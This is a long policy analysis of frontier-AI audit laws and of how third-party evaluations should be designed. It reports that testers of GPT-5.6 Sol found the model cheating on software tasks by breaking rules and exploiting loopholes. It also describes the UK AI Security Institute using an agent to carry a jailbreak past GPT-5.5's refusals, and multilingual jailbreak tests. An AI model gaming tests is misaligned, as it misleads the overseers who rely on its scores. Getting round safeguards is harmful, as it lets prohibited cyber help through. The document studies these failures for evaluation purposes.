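| Large | Over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
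| Very large | Over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

A company reaches a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, counting its affiliates. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore avoid both the yearly audit and the IVO, unless an affiliate had the revenue. This gap is strange because the bill elsewhere covers models that a company uses only internally.

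A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If training a dangerous model eventually takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover its developer.

In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

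The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If the requirements were only that a framework name its danger thresholds, a developer could choose absurdly high ones. The compliance audit would come close to testing whether a framework is adequate if the requirements set the thresholds themselves.

### Licensed judges of adequacy

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and would report at least every six months. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or other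 serious crime, or a model evading control.

This division of labour is new. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, from June 2026, had licensed auditors check compliance every six months. The July bill kept the compliance audit but made it yearly, and gave the licensed assessors the harder question.

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As a simplified example in dollars, suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $30 billion, and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never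 happened, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree. The formula also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit aren't the ones who bear the risk.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out which benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The government would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but each IVO could work differently within them.

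Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and so has a stake in it, argues that this is the bill's main strength, because competing assessors can keep improving their methods. But the developer chooses which IVO to hire, so IVOs might also compete by being lenient.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO misled the government about its plan, departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong incentive to record the faults they find.

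The threat of losing its licence is a weaker incentive for an IVO if only a disaster would reveal its mistake. Suppose an IVO approves a poorly protected model that has a 2% chance each year of causing a visible catastrophe. The chance of five years without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so a lenient IVO would probably keep its client and its licence. The Under Secretary could catch the mistake sooner by ordering a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" the original findings. That power may do more to keep assessors honest than the threat of revocation after a disaster. Lawsuits would do little to deter leniency, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

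There may also be too few assessors. A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO starts, at the earliest, one year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence, so it never starts if nobody qualifies. Even if the government wrote its licensing rules in 180 days and licensed someone immediately, about two years could pass between enactment and the first IVO report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the market every year, including the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and independence, and the barriers to entry.

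### What happens after a bad assessment

A developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or leaves out a required report would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so one continuing violation would cost it less than 1% of its revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry such a company more.

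The consequences are less clear if the developer cooperates with the assessment but does little about the IVO's recommendations. After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it has responded or will respond to them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must pass that opinion to the Under Secretary. The FRONTIER Act sets no express penalty for declining a recommendation. Future regulations might add one, because the Under Secretary would have to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

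The government's strongest power would be an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

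Fathom objects that the government needs more ways to make companies close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's wording may be broader than that objection assumes. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, these definitions cover a model that is dangerous today even if any disaster is years away, though a court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

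### State law and the bill's prospects

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

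The federal rules would override stricter state ones, which lawyers call pre-emption. Developers would follow one rule across the country, and the sponsors want to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a patchwork of state regulations. But if the federal rules turned out weak, Illinois couldn't require a stricter audit.

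Support for audits is broader than support for pre-emption. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September 2026, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December.

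Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections and that Trahan was reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. Her version would override state laws only where they are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that her outline, dated 19 November, would set a federal minimum standard and that she had not yet published the bill text.

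H.R. 9925 expires if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would probably have to introduce a successor. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier-safety laws but considers the scope and timing uncertain because the other party still holds the White House.

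### Review by the government itself

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, access to covered models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

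Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The clearances matter because testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require details that the government keeps secret, and a private assessor without those details could miss the most dangerous answers.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer rejects voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), from his office, called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth".

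A weakness of Gottheimer's bill is that a developer may release a model if the government misses its review deadline. An NSA unit that could run two 60-day reviews at a time would finish about twelve a year. If developers submitted twenty models in a year, eight could be released unreviewed. But without the deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely, so the remedy is probably to fund the reviews properly.

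The timing of the review is harder to fix. A review before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened while the model was still unreleased. An IVO's assessment would cover internal use and continue all year, but an IVO might have neither the NSA's secrets nor any power to stop a release. The two bills could complement each other, but Congress would have to reconcile them. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials may restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders, unless another law expressly says otherwise.

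Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Other proposals focus more directly on stopping dangerous systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is separately drafting a bill on testing and auditing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would give the government that power. The draft would also give AI companies a duty of care, which normally means a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. A company might breach such a duty by following an unreasonable framework, even if it broke no promise.

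### Registers and legal shields in California

Two California bills from 2025 propose lighter approaches. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and require auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits. People could report misconduct by enrolled auditors to the agency. This would make auditors easier to find and hold responsible. But enrolment is less demanding than an IVO licence, because the agency would not have to decide whether an auditor's methods work, and the register would not specify what an audit should test.

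SB 813 relies on developers' fear of lawsuits. An early version would have the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer could decline certification, but it would then face those lawsuits without the extra protection.

Reducing liability for certified developers could work without a large regulator, and it would let certifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate. But developers would seek certification only to the extent that they expected to lose lawsuits. If a developer thought a certificate would save it $10 million in damages, it would not accept a safeguard that cost it $50 million in sales. A certifier's mistake might also make it harder for injured people to win compensation.

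### Presumption of conformity in Europe

The European Union has long used a similar idea, called presumption of conformity, for products such as machinery and toys. The law states a duty in general terms, and standards bodies write the technical details. Once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A company may use another method but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

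The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

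Developers of frontier models still have no harmonised standard to rely on for the safety duties. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to begin work in 2023, but that request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two organisations missed their original 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

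A Code of Practice applies until harmonised standards are ready. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but it doesn't give them the full legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To use it, the developer must compare the models' scores on suitable benchmarks and check for differences that might raise the risk. The second is for a developer that searched early for outside evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. That developer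 must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions seem reasonable, since repeating a long evaluation for a small variant of a tested model would be wasteful, and a developer can't hire experts who don't exist. But the developer itself compares the models and searches for the experts, so it has considerable influence over whether an outsider evaluates the model. The Commission's AI Office limits this influence by receiving the developer's framework and a report on each model. It can also demand more information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

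### Governments that have not legislated

The voluntary White House Accord does not specify what outside assessors must test, so a signatory could satisfy it with either a narrow compliance audit or a thorough evaluation of its safeguards. Australia's government announced a plan in November 2026 but had not drafted the law, so it is not yet clear which of these the law would require.

### A weak framework followed exactly

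An imaginary developer, Larch, has a framework that treats a model as dangerous if it can break into a well-defended practice network at least half the time, with one attempt per test. Larch's new model succeeds 30% of the time, so the company releases it without extra safeguards, as the framework allows. Larch runs every test on schedule, publishes every report and does not lie.

Real attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower. Larch's framework did not require anyone to measure it.

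| Regime | Would it catch the weakness? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Larch published its framework and followed it |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The auditor would find full compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Probably not | It would help only if federal minimum requirements ruled out single-attempt testing |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Probably | The IVO judges the framework itself, but only if Larch is very large |
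| American AI Security Act | Probably | The NSA would examine the model for cyber capabilities, provided that it finished in time |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably | Outside evaluators or the AI Office could reject the single-attempt test |
| California SB 813 | Perhaps | A certifier could refuse, but Larch doesn't have to apply |
| California AB 1405 | No | The bill regulates auditors, not frameworks |
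| White House Accord | Unclear | The accord doesn't settle what the assessor tests |

SB 53 could help here because it requires Larch to publish its framework. A journalist or rival could then spot the single-attempt rule and embarrass the company into changing it. But that depends on Larch describing its tests in enough detail, and its lawyers would be safest describing them vaguely.

Larch also might not fix the weakness once it is caught. An IVO could recommend testing with ten attempts, and Larch could reply within 14 days that it planned to study the matter. The IVO would call this inadequate, and Larch would then have to report that opinion to the Under Secretary. Larch might still leave the model on sale unless new regulations required the change or the Secretary issued an emergency order. By contrast, Larch would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

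Whether a developer needs an IVO also depends on its revenue. If Larch had $3 billion in revenue over three years, the FRONTIER Act would class it as large but not very large, so it would never need one. Yet its model would be just as useful to a hacker as an identical one from a richer company. The higher threshold spares smaller developers the cost of continuing assessment, but capability would be a better guide to which companies need that assessment.

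### One standard or many audits

The regimes have begun to converge on paper. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and define catastrophe in very similar terms, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. This is partly because legislators copy one another. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the law firm DLA Piper's view that the FRONTIER Act's predecessor appeared to draw on frontier laws from California, New York and Illinois. Both European and American rules call for a written framework, reports on individual models and prompt notice of serious incidents.

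The regimes have no common pass mark, so a model could meet one regime's requirements and fail another's even if no one made a mistake. The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Under the European code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge. The NSA would make its own recommendations, and SB 53 lets the developer set the threshold.

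The number of checks could also grow quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that releases four major models a year would need one compliance audit and at least two IVO reports. Gottheimer's bill would add four NSA reviews. The European code could require four outside evaluations, and Illinois one more audit if its law survived. That makes twelve outside reviews a year, not counting any required by other countries.

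Some of this work would overlap. The FRONTIER Act expects an IVO to say whether the developer conformed to its framework, which the yearly auditor also assesses. Nothing in the bill expressly stops the same organisation from doing both jobs, which would save time. A second opinion is more useful on a hard question, such as whether a biological safeguard would hold, than on whether a company filed its reports.

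Trahan's change would make the federal rules a minimum rather than a maximum. Duplication would become more likely, because states could keep stricter audits. This seems acceptable while the federal rules are untested, since a single national standard helps only if it is a good one. Congress could reduce the duplication by letting a federal assessment count towards a state's requirements where the two overlap.

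California's SB 53 already allows a small form of mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts a check made under another's system instead of repeating it. For incident reports, the state can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the designated rule counts as having complied with the state's.

Governments can recognise a foreign assessor, verdict or test result. Recognising an assessor is the most familiar approach. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved American bodies can certify some products, such as telecoms equipment, against European rules, and European bodies can do the same for American rules. Manufacturers can therefore have their products checked at home, even though the rules still differ. The EU AI Act allows similar agreements for the bodies that check high-risk systems. This doesn't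 help with frontier models, because the Act doesn't require such a body to certify them.

The FRONTIER Act might allow something similar in practice. An IVO can subcontract part of its assessment to a specialist, who must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An organisation that evaluates a model under the European code could therefore also work for an American IVO and run the tests once for both. The IVO would still be responsible for the conclusion of the American assessment.

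Recognising a verdict is much harder. The EU would have to accept that an American IVO had weighed benefits against risks correctly, including risks to Europeans. It would have even less evidence to judge by if the verdict came from the NSA and rested on classified tests. Few governments would let an ally decide which dangerous products their citizens may use, and they would be right to hesitate.

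Sharing test results requires less of governments. If evaluators found that Larch's model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks, an IVO, the AI Office and an Australian regulator could each apply their own threshold to that figure. But breaking into 12 networks with one attempt at each would indicate much greater capability than doing so with ten attempts at each, and none of these laws or bills sets the number of attempts.

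## What a common evaluation protocol has to fix

The number of attempts is one of about a dozen choices a tester makes, and several others can change a score just as much. An evaluation protocol is the written record of these choices, including the tasks, model version, tools, attempts, scoring and report format. If two testers follow the same protocol, a large difference between their results probably reflects a difference between the models. Otherwise, it may only reflect differences in how they ran the tests.

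For example, two outside assessors, Ames and Bell, have each agreed to test whether Larch's imaginary model can break into well-defended computer networks. Both are competent and honest, and neither knows what the other is doing.

### The scenario and the tasks

Ames and Bell first need to agree on a threat scenario, a description of who might misuse the model and how. Ames pictures an amateur who asks a chatbot for instructions and follows them by hand, so Ames writes exam questions. Bell pictures a criminal group that gives the model hacking tools and lets it work alone for hours, so Bell builds practice networks. A model can explain hacking badly and still be good at it, so Ames might report low cyber capability and Bell high, and both would be right about what they tested.

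The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, list what they are leaving out, and explain why the tasks are a fair measure of it. That explanation is often weak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that reviewers ask, for example, whether a capture-the-flag exercise tests real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles, and whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or general knowledge of microbiology.

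The mix of tasks matters even if Ames also decides to use practice networks. Suppose the model breaks into 60% of easy networks and 10% of hard ones. Ames uses 30 easy networks and 10 hard ones, so the model should get into about 19 of the 40, or 48%. Bell uses 10 easy networks and 30 hard ones, so the same model should get into about 9, or 23%. A common protocol can prevent this discrepancy by fixing the task set or by requiring a separate score for each level of difficulty.

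### The model and its safeguards

Developers keep adjusting a model until its release, so one evaluator may receive a version three weeks older than another's. Companies that host the same model can also run it differently. Some store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can make it less capable. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators record who served the model and compare a few early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean something is wrong with their copy.

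Safeguards make a larger difference. Suppose Larch's model breaks into 12 of 40 networks with its safeguards off. With them on, it refuses to try on 25 networks and breaks into 4 of the others. Ames tests with safeguards on and reports 10%, while Bell tests with them off and reports 30%. Ames has measured roughly what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and Bell has measured roughly what someone could do after stealing it or getting round its safeguards. Both figures are useful, but a reader who sees only the 10% could mistake the model's refusals for a lack of ability.

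A protocol for testing safeguards must also specify how much effort the attacker puts in. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that carried a successful trick from one message to the next and reused it after each refusal. They obtained prohibited cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. A tester who only typed clever prompts by hand might well have reported that the safeguards held.

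### Elicitation and the harness

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. Ames uses a simple one that lets the model type commands. Bell's also retries failed commands and condenses the record of a long session so that the model doesn't lose track of it. OpenAI found that condensing the record improved GPT-5.5's results on long cyber tasks.

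The computing budget also affects scores. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. The model was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that in such cases testers present the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A common protocol should give every model the same harness and budget when the aim is to compare models. But this can understate what a particular model can do, because a harness that suits one model may hold back another. OpenAI therefore advises testers to keep the set-up fixed for a comparison and to use the strongest credible set-up for a claim about capability. NAAIMES similarly wants testers to score every model's output in the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings when the aim is to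 find out what a model can do.

A protocol could require both kinds of run, though this would take more computing. OpenAI already asks people who test its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex. It also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a fixed harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. Rivals could reasonably object that OpenAI's models have probably had more training with Codex than other models have. They would more easily accept a harness built on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing framework.

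Testers can also overdo elicitation. If Bell spends a month adjusting prompts until the model does well on 40 particular networks, the final score partly measures how well the prompts fit those networks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends tuning on some tasks and reporting results only on others. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but says the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

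If Ames follows this advice with 40 networks, about 30 go to exploration and tuning and only 10 are left for the final score.

### How much ten attempts can show

Ames makes one attempt on each of the 10 remaining networks, and the model succeeds three times. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a much weaker or stronger model could easily have got the same result by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

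The exact method finds the two ends of this range separately. The upper end is the true rate, *p*, at which a model would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5% of such tests:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸ + 120*p*³(1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.025

The four terms are the chances of exactly zero, one, two and three successes. The solution, about 65%, is the upper end of the range. The lower end is about 7%, the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of tests. So Ames can say with some confidence that the model breaks into between 7% and 65% of networks of this kind, a range wide enough to include both a nuisance and a serious weapon.

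A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in four. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. For 100 failures in a row, the same calculation gives about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same result, so a tester who wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs about 300 attempts with no success.

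Small tests are also bad at comparing models. Suppose Ames and Bell each run ten attempts on models with the same true success rate of 45%. Their results will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so a headline that one model scored 60% and the other 30% would often describe nothing but chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each tester needs roughly

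7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90 attempts.

The 7.84 comes from the two error rates, and the terms in brackets measure how much each result varies by chance. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. Telling 30% from 40% takes about 350 attempts for each result.

Repeating the same tasks does not always make the estimate more precise. Ames could make ten attempts on each of the ten networks and get 30 successes in 100. If the attempts were independent, the interval would narrow to about 21–40%. But if the model always breaks into the same three networks and always fails on the other seven, the nine extra attempts per network show only that it is consistent. The range for its success rate on new networks is still 7–65%. A protocol should therefore fix both the number of different tasks and the number of attempts at each.

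The protocol also has to specify how to combine results from repeated attempts. If evaluators report only that a model broke into 12 of 40 networks within ten attempts each, the average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 3% (12 successes in 400) to 30% (120 in 400). Even the 3% rate could be dangerous, because at $50 an attempt a break-in would cost about $1,700 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. OpenAI therefore suggests considering the expected cost of each success when reporting results.

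### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much a test result can depend on the scoring rule, even when the only question is whether the model completed the task.

METR gives a model software tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. However, Sol often got credit for tasks by breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness.

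METR had three ways to treat these attempts, and R&D World gives the results of all three:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and recorded attempts are the same. If a safety framework set a danger threshold at 40 hours, Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The choice of rule also affects Sol's rank. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol is either behind it or perhaps far ahead.

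Excluding the doubtful attempts gave the least precise estimate because, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours relies mainly on extending the curve beyond the data.

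METR rightly published all three numbers, though it considered none of them a robust measurement. It had faced a milder version of the problem with GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating. That result was still somewhat useful, but Sol's depends more on the scoring rule than on anything the test measured.

METR's usual rule seems the best default, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the work. But it would be wrong to treat every unexpected shortcut as a failure. If Larch's model breaks into a practice network using a password that Ames left in the test folder by mistake, the attempt is little evidence that it could break into real networks. The attempt should count if the model gets in through a genuine security flaw that Ames didn't know about, because a real attacker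 could do the same. The protocol could have testers judge whether the shortcut would exist outside the test, and require them to report how the score would change if they judged differently. It would also have to specify who reviews the attempts and how they settle disagreements, because the score depends on which attempts the reviewers classify as cheating.

### From a score to a decision

A score of 30% means little without human results to compare it with. Ames finds that professional hackers given two days break into half the networks, while Bell finds that computing students given an afternoon break into one in twenty. The model therefore looks mediocre in Ames's report and alarming in Bell's. Professionals are the right comparison if the worry is that the model could replace them, and students are the right one if the worry is that it could give amateurs new abilities. The human group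 must also be large enough, since three successes in ten attempts are as uncertain for people as for a model. METR bases its time horizons on how long people take to complete the tasks, so if those people had taken twice as long, every model's time horizon would double.

The decision threshold then determines what follows from the score. Under Larch's framework, a model counts as dangerous once its success rate reaches 50%. This model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ames compares the threshold with the best estimate, 30%, and clears the model. Bell clears a model only if the test rules out a rate of 50%, and doesn't clear this one because the upper end of the confidence interval is 65%. The two assessors therefore reach different decisions even if they agree about every attempt.

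Bell's rule is more cautious and gives developers a better incentive. Under Ames's rule, a developer gains nothing by paying for a larger test once it has a score below the threshold. Under Bell's, a model passes a ten-attempt test only if it succeeds at most once, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass only about 15% of the time. A developer who believes that such a model is safe therefore has a reason to fund more tasks. If the model succeeds on 30 of 100 different networks, the upper end of the interval falls to 40% and the model passes. The disadvantage is that larger tests cost more, especially when each task takes an agent many hours.

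The final report determines whether readers can learn what choices were made in the earlier steps. If Ames and Bell publish only "10%" and "30%", readers will assume that one of them made a mistake. An added page from each on the version, safeguards, harness, budget and scoring would let readers see that they tested different things.

### What the existing guidance settles

Several organisations have written guidance on these steps, each for a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes practices its member companies use or have considered. It divides outside assessments into three kinds: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

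The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, from December 2025, covers the conditions under which evaluators work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write it, says it applies the standard by disclosing its funding and the model configurations it could use, choosing its own methods, controlling its analysis, and not letting developers redact unfavourable findings. These conditions make a report more trustworthy but not necessarily easier to compare with others, because two evaluators with full control over their methods may choose different ones.

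OpenAI's playbook is the most detailed of these documents on harnesses and budgets. It comes from a company whose own models are under test, but most of its advice would make it harder for a developer to get away with a weak evaluation. It doesn't try to settle how to test a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive its users when nobody has asked it to.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote AI 800-2 for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another model grades the output. CAISI (2026) released a draft for public comment early that year. NAAIMES based its own guidance on the draft and took from it three aims for a protocol: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. These aims can conflict because realistic tasks are usually expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

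STREAM is a standard for what developers publish about their tests, so a developer could score well on it by describing a poor test in full. *STREAM (ChemBio)* starts with chemical and biological benchmarks and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It helps developers present their results clearly and outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail.

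| Document | What it mainly settles | What it leaves to the tester or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum report | The purposes of an outside assessment and the skills and access each needs | Nearly all settings, and when to hire an assessor |
| AEF-1 | Independence, disclosure and minimum working conditions | The choice of test and method |
| OpenAI playbook | Which harness suits which claim, and what to disclose | Tasks, sample size and pass mark |
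| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice in designing and running automated benchmarks | The particular benchmark, its settings and any pass mark |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | What a published report should contain | How good the test has to be |

Ames and Bell could follow all five documents and still get different scores, though their reports would show why. The documents mostly tell testers to choose carefully and disclose their choices. None sets the number of attempts or the danger threshold for a particular test, and a shared pass mark would need both.

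The gap is largest for AI agents. NAAIMES's guidance does not cover agents, safeguard tests, tests of a model's tendencies or the interpretation of results, although NAAIMES says that much of its advice applies to agents too. A test of whether a model can break into a network by itself is an agent test, and so were the tests in which models got into real systems in 2026. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), NAAIMES members name agents as a priority for their next guidance.

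The guidance also leaves some tension between disclosure and safety. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI safety institute wants evaluators to state why they built a test, which risks it addresses and where its results apply, but would let them withhold details such as dangerous biological data or successful jailbreaks. The need to keep tasks secret is a poor reason to withhold the protocol, because an evaluator can usually publish the number of attempts and the scoring rule without helping anyone build a weapon.

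### What happened when organisations ran common tests

The international network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began testing models jointly in 2024. In a pilot that November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a supplied text. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access.

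In a second exercise, in early 2025, the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated thousands of prompts about subjects such as crime, privacy and jailbreaking. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and particularly weak against jailbreaking, and that people still had to check the automatic grader. This complicates any common protocol, because the translation or grader can make the same test easier in some countries.

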